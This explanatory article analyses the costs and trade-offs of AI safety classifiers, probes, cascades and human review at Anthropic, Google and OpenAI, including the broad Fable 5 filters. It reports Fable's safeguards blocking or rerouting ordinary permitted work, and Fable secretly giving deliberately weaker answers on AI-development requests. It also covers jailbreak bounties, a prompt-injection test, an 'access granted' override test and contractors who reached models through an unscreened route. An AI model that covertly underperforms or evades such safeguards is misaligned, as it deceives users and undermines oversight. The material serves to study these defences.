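Other researchers have seen the same effect. Majhi and colleagues found that a word-counting classifier and a small neural network shared only 23% of their errors on familiar prompts. In the 2025 tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their second stage alone, because the first classifier screened out more of the false alarms the second would have raised than of the harmful content it would have caught.

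### What Anthropic's changes added up to

Anthropic's sequence of systems began with a change that raised the cost. The exchange classifier, which reads each response together with its prompt, used a Haiku-sized model on responses that a smaller model had previously read. It needed no training of its own, since the researchers found that their existing input classifier did the job well. But it cost 50% more than the pair of classifiers it replaced, and the later changes had to bring that cost down. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which Cunningham and colleagues reported the results in January 2026, gives these figures:

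| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities found / attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 / 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 / 198,000 |

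The cost fell by a factor of about 43 from the second row to the last. Newer models and engineering account for a factor of 3, the first cascade for 1.8 and the switch to a probe for 8. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the formula gives roughly the reported cost at that rate. If running the updated Haiku-based classifier on all traffic would cost 50, a third of the 150 in the table, running it on 5.5% would cost about 2.8. The reported 3.5 is a little higher, perhaps because suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

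The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of Anthropic's January 2025 system, but the two rates were measured differently. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless questions. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, rightly or wrongly, during a month in which it scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The two numbers are therefore not directly comparable, although they often appear together as evidence that false alarms fell by almost nine-tenths.

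The researchers' own version of the earlier pair, shown in the table, is a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall to 0.050% is about a third. The cheapest system refused more than the two before it, at 500 queries per million compared with 360 for the cascade without a probe. That difference could come from the probe, the choice of threshold or a change in traffic, since the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. For a provider, 140 extra refusals per million queries is a small drawback next to an eightfold saving, though it may matter more to the customers whose queries are refused.

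Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last system and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A vulnerability counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No red-teamer found a jailbreak that got answers this detailed to all eight.

One finding is too few to establish a rate. If the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bug bounty's rules also changed over time, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The results support the conclusion that the cheap system is no easier to break than the expensive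 ones, which is enough to make it the better choice, but they do not yet show that it is harder to break.

### Probes and very long prompts

Google also runs probes on Gemini, its main family of models. These draw on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the paper were more than 10,000 times cheaper than using a language model as the classifier.

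The main obstacle was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as an entire codebase with a question at the end. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in such prompts, because a 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt and barely changes the average. A more complex probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, still missed 88%.

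Taking the highest score in the prompt instead of the average solves that problem, but in a million tokens, something harmless is likely to score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a design that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

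Training a probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, missing 1.3%, but cost 22 times as much. The activations for such prompts do not fit in the chips' memory, so the system has to keep moving data in and out. With the better design, the researchers could train on short prompts alone.

They then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models. In this cascade, the probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends only the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and the best results came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash. Under the simple formula, escalating 8% would give a saving of only about twelvefold, so either the fiftyfold saving and the 8% figure describe different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average.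 Using the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than Flash at every level of cost.

The probes' apparent accuracy depends on how errors are weighted. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is reasonable because real attacks are rare. On this measure, their chosen probe had an error of 2.6%, close to Flash's 2.0%. But it missed 42% of the attacks that another AI model had disguised, while Flash missed 21%. For attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. The researchers declined to name a single best design because the error bars were wide. They also tested the probes only on prompts, so they did not measure how well the probes would judge a response as the model writes it.

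### Moving checks off the waiting time

A slow classifier uses the provider's computing power and makes the customer wait. A cascade reduces both the computing and the waiting, because only escalated exchanges go through the second check. If 5% of exchanges need a second check that takes two seconds, it adds an average of 0.1 seconds per exchange, although that 5% wait the full two seconds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system for Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers first read the model's internal activations. If they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the response on the customer's screen while a separate check decides whether it can continue. Because a false alarm at the first stage only causes a pause, the provider can set a low threshold for triggering the check.

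With asynchronous review, the provider runs the expensive classifier while the customer reads the response, or afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to wait for it. This doesn't reduce the amount of computation, but a review that can be delayed by an hour can in principle run on machines that would otherwise be idle. The provider can also review only a sample of traffic, which saves computation but leaves the rest unreviewed.

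But the review may come too late. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the review takes four seconds, the customer receives 200 more tokens before the system can act, and a review the next day can only affect what the customer does afterwards. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If that is right, a review that leads to a ban after the third step still prevents most of the help. A late review is little use when a single answer does the damage, such as a message that encourages someone to harm themselves that night.

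### Where the savings run out

Using a probe requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with public weights. A company building on another firm's API receives only text, so if it wants its own screening, for example to enforce rules that the provider does not, it has to pay for a separate classifier. It can still arrange several classifiers in a cascade, but the first stage will cost more than a probe.

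A probe also works with only one model, because its weights correspond to particular positions in that model's activations. Another model's positions have different meanings, and there may be more or fewer of them. Anthropic used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments and had to fit a new probe for Sonnet 4.5. Fitting is cheap. Cunningham and colleagues found that they could train several probes at once on the same activations, and that recomputing the activations was faster than storing and reloading them. But the provider still has to test the new probe for each model before relying on it. A separate classifier takes less work to move between models because it reads ordinary text.

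Cascades and probes are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt, because the second stage never checks anything that gets past the first. Kramár's team found that their methods did little to stop such attackers.

Cheaper checks do not guarantee lower total costs, since a provider can spend the savings on more checks. OpenAI, for example, has added monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does not give a percentage for the cost of this monitoring or indicate whether a cheap first stage reduces most of the text that the expensive classifiers must process.

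## What does it take to build and maintain the classifiers?

Staff and contractors write the rules, label examples, attack the finished system and read what it flags. They do much of this work before launch and repeat part of it whenever attackers get past the classifiers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a budget for this work, so any dollar estimate depends partly on assumed wages and prices.

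### From a written policy to a live classifier

Building a classifier begins with a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution for its weapons classifiers. The policy has to define what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, or a rule about nerve agents will also catch questions about pesticides. To test its general usage policy, Anthropic works with outside specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, and checks how Claude responds to difficult prompts in those areas. Sometimes the remedy is cheaper than a classifier. Before the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic work out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter-information service.

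The next cost is training examples. Having a language model write 100,000 exchanges of 1,500 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $2,250. Human labels cost more. In late 2021, OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company whose staff in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text for a classifier. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers told the magazine that they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. Each label therefore cost somewhere between 45 cents and $1.61, and 30,000 labels would cost $13,500 to $48,000. Labelling text about weapons may require a scientist. At an assumed $100 an hour and ten exchanges an hour, 30,000 labels would cost $300,000.

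Training the classifier costs very little by comparison. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as running it. Training a 4-billion-parameter classifier on those 150 million tokens three times takes about 10¹⁹ operations, or under eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that costs less than $25.

Setting the threshold requires a lot of ordinary traffic because flags are rare. The standard error of a count of k flags is roughly √k, so a provider needs about 384 flags to estimate its flag rate to within 10% with 95% confidence. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newest published system, it would need about 770,000 exchanges to get that many flags. Someone then has to read the flagged exchanges to find out how many are false alarms, which would take 32 hours at five minutes each.

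This is a reason to run a shadow deployment, as Anthropic did for a month. It blocks nothing, so it harms no customers, but the provider pays to run two systems at once and waits longer to switch to the better one.

Red-teaming takes the most hours of any step with published figures. Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, which recruits freelance hackers to look for flaws. Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak answered. A language model graded the answers by how much of the expected harmful detail they contained. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and surveyed active participants to check this figure. The often-quoted "more than 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of that range.

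Paying participants $100 an hour for 4,720 hours of testing would cost $472,000. Anthropic paid for results instead, so participants whose jailbreaks answered none of the questions presumably earned nothing. This approach can get a provider with a strong classifier a lot of testing for little money, as long as participants still think they could win.

Outside groups also test the classifiers, separately from the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the newer system. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, taxpayers are funding some of the most useful work on Anthropic's classifiers.

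The core team can be small. Cunningham and colleagues credit ten people besides managers: three for developing the probes, three for the exchange and two-stage classifiers, three for red-teaming or supporting it, and one for monitoring on live traffic. If each cost $600,000 a year and spent half a year on the system, their work would cost $3 million. This estimate excludes the policy, enforcement and threat-intelligence staff who also work on Anthropic's safeguards, some of whom watch hacker forums for new methods of attack.

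Classifiers need updating after release because attackers find new jailbreaks, each new main model needs a newly fitted probe, and the rules may turn out to be too broad, as they did for the biology classifiers that Anthropic retrained in August 2026. Making a new classifier can take under an hour, so most of the delay and labour in an update comes from collecting examples and testing.

### Training a classifier or having a model read the policy

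A conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from examples labelled according to it, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take the written policy as input along with each text, so the provider can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner works the same way.

OpenAI recommends this design when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, when examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI still needed human judgement to build Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts.

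OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 and the general-purpose models OpenAI made them from. The first column of results comes from an internal test with several policies at once. The other two columns are F1 scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and on ToxicChat, a public set of messages sent to a chatbot.

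| Model | Several policies at once | 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates accuracy on individual policies, because a model gets credit for a text only if it is right about every policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. The special training clearly helped, since both safeguard models beat their general-purpose versions on every test. Size mattered much less, and the smaller safeguard model did slightly better than the larger one on ToxicChat.

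The table does not include a conventional classifier trained for the task. OpenAI reports separately that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the gap, so a provider cannot tell from the report how much accuracy those labels would add.

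The running costs are easier to estimate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single H100, according to its download page. If each of one million exchanges has 1,000 tokens and requires a 500-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning, a chip that can read 10,000 tokens a second or write 2,000 would read for about 42 hours and write for about 28. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $210. A trained classifier with one billion parameters, which reads only the exchange and writes nothing, would cost about $16 if reading time is proportional to the number of parameters used for each token.

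The choice then depends on how much traffic passes between one change of policy and the next:

break-even traffic = cost of retraining / (cost per exchange of the reasoning model − cost per exchange of the trained classifier)

If new labels, staff time and testing cost $50,000 per change, the break-even point is about 260 million exchanges. A service with one million exchanges a day would take almost nine months to reach it, so the reasoning model would save money if changes came more often than that. A service with 100 million a day would reach it in under three days. At that size, having the reasoning model read everything makes sense only for short periods, such as just after a launch, when OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner most heavily. At other times, a large provider can use the reasoning model as the second stage of a cascade.

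A model that follows written instructions can also be misled by them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say "access granted" against the developer's instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the general-purpose versions. These were chat tests, so a provider would still need to test how often an attacker could get a classifier to return a false "safe" verdict. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy, so it is less reliable for checking the verdict.

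### Who reads the flagged conversations?

Human review can cost more than the classifier. A service with 100 million exchanges a day and a flag rate of 0.05% would produce 50,000 flags a day. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 2,500 hours a day and cost about $23 million a year at $25 an hour, or half as much at the rate OpenAI paid Sama. Reading one flag in ten would cut the cost by 90%, but the provider would learn about most of the classifier's errors only when customers complained.

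Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million accounts banned from July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each ban, the company would need about 120 full-time reviewers for bans alone. Much of this work is probably automated, but the total does not separate automatic bans from those a person decided.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material. About 84% came from matching images against known material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. A person may have to check what this classifier flags, because no one has already identified the material.

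Human reviewers' time is scarce enough that Anthropic accepts many missed cases to save it when monitoring its own staff's use of Claude. According to thezvi, automated stages pick out the most worrying records of the model's work, and researchers read about 50 of them a week. The second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

Outsourcing lowers the price of that time. The Sama workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to Time, far less than the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid their employer. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and one told the magazine of recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Clients and contractors have no standard way to warn workers about such material before they accept a job. A provider can reduce the harm with shorter shifts, counselling and better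 pay, all of which raise the cost of each label.

That evidence is several years old and concerns labelling for training, and there appears to be little public information about what reviewers at AI providers earn today. Language models have taken over some of the labelling and first-pass review, so fewer people should see the worst material. The conversations that still reach a person are likely to be the hardest to judge and may be among the most disturbing.

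### Covering every route into a model

A classifier protects only the access routes on which it runs. Customers reach a model through a chat service, an API or another company's cloud, while employees, testers and contractors often have separate access. For example, Anthropic says it screens its own products for known child abuse images, so a cloud company that resells Claude may need its own check. A provider with five models, six routes and four classifiers has 120 combinations to connect and test.

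Screening in more languages requires more testing. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 84% in French and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions that these scores do not directly measure classification performance, but a provider that tests its classifiers only in English could easily miss a similar gap.

Exemptions are harder to manage than ordinary routes. Anthropic gives some users access without the blocking classifiers because vetted biologists and red-teamers may need it. Each exemption depends on a setting that turns the protection off, and someone can apply that setting to the wrong traffic.

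Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

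The cause was a software flag, a marker attached to a request, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers received no alerts and nobody could find the exchanges later without searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no checks capable of keeping out the attackers the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer.

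After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine for every million exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same systems, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse.

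Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reasonable, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having caught the dangerous transcripts, since staff read only 92. Anthropic also now considers other gaps of this kind more likely. Its previous risk report, in February 2026, did not cover the feedback platforms, and the company has changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

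Screening all 133 million exchanges would have cost about $2 million over eleven months, even at the 1.6 cents per exchange of Anthropic's first system, a figure for much longer prompts. Saving on computing therefore cannot explain the gap. There was no check that the classifiers were running. A provider can run such a check by sending a test prompt that should trigger a block through every route every day, and 120 such prompts cost next to nothing. Keeping a complete list of routes is expensive because someone has to know about every internal tool and vendor platform and find out when one changes.

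The Next Web also describes a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The models could be reached this way for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview was available without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not obtain the model's weights or any customer data.

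thezvi takes the contractor gap as a sign that people who defeat the classifiers may often do so by finding a route where they do not run. Thousands of hours of red-teaming on the main product would not reveal such a route. A provider that has already spent heavily on jailbreak resistance may therefore gain more from an engineer who checks for unprotected routes than from another round of bounties.

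### Building or buying

A company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model can buy screening as a service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charge for moderation by the amount of text. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters each. Microsoft's list price in 2025 was about $0.38 for the same amount. Both prices may have changed since. OpenAI's Moderation endpoint is free but applies OpenAI's own categories.

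An exchange of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters of English, or four units. One million such exchanges would cost:

| Option | Cost per million exchanges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation endpoint | Free |
| Amazon content filters (December 2024 price) | $600 |
| Microsoft text moderation (2025 price) | About $1,520 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on a fully used H100 | About $210 |
| Small trained classifier on a fully used H100 | About $16 |

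The last two rows include only the cost of the chip and assume it is always busy. Renting an H100 for a month at $3 an hour costs about $2,160 whether or not anyone uses it. A company with one million exchanges a month would pay that full amount to run gpt-oss-safeguard, more than either cloud service would charge. The model becomes cheaper than Amazon's service at about 3.6 million exchanges a month, and one chip could handle about ten million. OpenAI's licence lets companies use and modify the model for free, but they still need an engineer to run it and someone to write the policy. A few days of the engineer's time could cost more than a month's rent for the chip.

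Renting a classifier works for common problems such as hate speech and sexual content, which many customers want to block in similar ways. It works poorly for weapons, because a weapons classifier needs specialist rules, months of attack data and preferably access to the main model's activations. The $3 million assumed for Anthropic's ten-person team is small for a provider that spends $10 billion a year on inference, since even a 1% compute overhead costs it $100 million. For a developer that spends $10 million a year on inference, the same team would add 30% to that spending, while running the finished system might add 1%.

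## What does a false alarm cost?

Dangerous requests about weapons are much rarer than prompts about self-harm, so nearly everything a weapons classifier flags is harmless. Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, 100 of them are dangerous, and the classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate for Anthropic's newest published weapons classifier. It would flag 500,000 exchanges a day, and even if it caught all 100 dangerous ones, only one flag in 5,000 would be correct. The figure of 100 is a guess, but even with 10,000 dangerous exchanges a day, at least 98% of the flags would be mistakes.

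A flag still raises the chance that an exchange is dangerous from one in ten million to one in 5,000. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could raise only 100 false alarms in a billion exchanges, about 5,000 times fewer than in this example. The provider therefore has to decide whether catching one dangerous exchange is worth several thousand false alarms.

### When is a block worth its mistakes?

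If p is the probability that an exchange is dangerous, the provider should act when:

p × (cost of a missed case) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

The break-even probability is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If wrongly blocking a message costs $2 and missing an insult costs $1, the provider should block only messages that have more than a two-thirds chance of being insults.

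For weapons, the break-even probability is far lower. Suppose a wrong block costs a customer two minutes of work at $60 an hour, or $2, and one in a million missed exchanges leads to an attack that does $10 billion of harm. A missed exchange then does $10,000 of harm on average, so the break-even probability is about one in 5,000, the same as the share of correct flags above. Each day, the 500,000 blocks would cost customers $1 million and prevent $1 million of harm.

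The false alarms would cost $365 million a year. For a provider with a $10 billion inference bill, screening with a 1% compute overhead would cost $100 million, less than a third as much. Customers bear most of the cost of false alarms, so an estimate based on the provider's spending can easily omit it.

The result depends heavily on the guess that one missed exchange in a million leads to an attack. If the rate were one in 100,000, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 50,000, and at one in ten million it would rise to about one in 500. No provider has the data to choose between these rates. The rule can still be used to work out what a provider would have to believe to justify its threshold.

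### How fallback changes the calculation

Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing makes a false alarm less harmful, because the customer still gets an answer. It also makes a correct flag less useful, because the weaker model may give an attacker some help.

Suppose a false alarm costs 50 cents with fallback instead of $2, and fallback prevents 70% of the harm that a block would. The break-even probability falls from one in 5,000 to about one in 14,000. If the 500,000 daily flags consist of a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, the sums might look like this:

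| Flags | Dangerous exchanges | Cost of blocking | Harm prevented by blocking | Cost of fallback | Harm prevented by fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with high scores | 60 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 | $420,000 |
| 400,000 with low scores | 40 | $800,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |

Blocking the low-scoring group costs twice as much as it saves, so a provider that could only block should raise its threshold and let that group through. Using fallback for that group is worthwhile. Blocking is still slightly better than fallback for the high-scoring group, which is a reason to use both.

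Tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 give some idea of how much better it is to fall back to another model than to refuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. When its safeguards diverted a task to Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, diverting a task lowered its chance of passing by about a quarter as much as refusing it would have. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

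Refusals lowered scores much more. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The safeguards must have stopped it from answering more than a third of the questions.

Fallback can also expose customers to attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read, and a weaker fallback model may be easier to fool. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) collects results for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. In one test, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through those requests. Fable itself produced 2,826 answers, none of which led to a successful attack.

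paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. The comparison is not quite fair, since the classifier probably diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable with the easier ones. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model includes a similar finding, that Fable with fallback measures as slightly less aligned than the same model without it, because the fallback models answer some requests it would have refused.

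### Why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with such broad filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. On Fable, classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, and many about cybersecurity, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons and was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers and about what the model could now do. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

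Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with a 0.05% flag rate per exchange, because a session of 100 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The average also doesn't show how unevenly users are affected. If 4% of users triggered the safeguards in every session and everyone else did in 1% of sessions, the average would still be just under 5%.

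Many of the people affected were doing ordinary work. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported fallbacks on harmless first messages, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable rerouted his routine incident response and forensics work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

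Some of these blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It puts incident response and debugging in the benign category, which the classifiers are not meant to block. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems, is high-risk dual-use, so blocking it was deliberate, though the tester loses as much as if it had been a mistake.

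Anthropic also deliberately blocked a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests so that fewer harmful requests would get through. It calls this a safety margin. The margin also makes jailbreaks less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that is unlikely to do harm. Fable's margin was larger than any earlier Claude model's.

Anthropic's figures support its argument that a broad biology filter was better than holding Fable back for weeks or months. Eight weeks of fallback in 5% of sessions affects fewer sessions than a three-day delay would. But fallback mostly affects the same people repeatedly, and a biologist who got Opus answers for two months gained little from the early release. Anthropic could also have launched with a narrower filter and accepted more risk. Whether that would have been better depends on the probability of harm, which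 nobody can measure.

One safeguard caused more anger than the biology filter because it was hidden. When users asked for help building advanced AI, Fable gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". Users who don't know about a fallback may rely on a bad answer instead of rephrasing the question or trying another model. Within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Willison recorded on his blog, and switched to a visible fallback.

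### A tighter filter, then two looser ones

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable returned on 1 July.

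Anthropic's own tests suggest that this classifier prevented little harm. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. When an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a missed case does almost no extra harm, so the threshold rule would not justify many extra false alarms. But Anthropic built the classifier while working with the government to resolve the dispute, and each further day of suspension kept all users from using the model.

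Anthropic's 7 August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

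Total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because the update did not change the cybersecurity filter. If biology had caused 40% of a product's fallbacks, the total would have fallen by 34%. In a coding tool, where few people ask about biology, the drop would have been smaller.

Programmers had to wait until Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September for a reduction in false alarms. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Anthropic also repeated the 85% figure for biology at the launch, but this appears to be the August improvement again, since the company says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

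Part of the September improvement came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old policy are therefore allowed. The classifier also became more accurate on work that was always permitted, such as secure coding, although it still blocks more of this work than the Opus 5 classifier does. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

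The remaining false alarms can reduce performance on difficult work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computational biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, though paddo points out that none of the tasks is about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic says the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so customers may lose less than five points.

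The average fallback rate for all sessions can understate how often fallbacks occur in some kinds of work. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, in an earlier test, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench led to a fallback, at least four times the average for all sessions.

### Did more dangerous requests get through?

False alarms can fall because a classifier improves or because its threshold is raised, so a fall doesn't show that the number of missed cases stayed the same. The August biology filter probably involved both. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says the company also moved the boundary to allow more. If the new filter blocks only what the old one blocked, it misses at least as many dangerous requests.

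For biology, Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no miss rate for either version, so an outsider cannot tell whether the 85% improvement added risk, or how much.

Anthropic published much more about cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in its coverage test. Even a classifier that catches all of 1,000 examples could have a true miss rate as high as about 0.3%, and real attackers may write prompts unlike any in the test. The best comparison over time comes from an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the model for each task and can go back and try again whenever the safeguards block it. In Anthropic's tests with this attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5.

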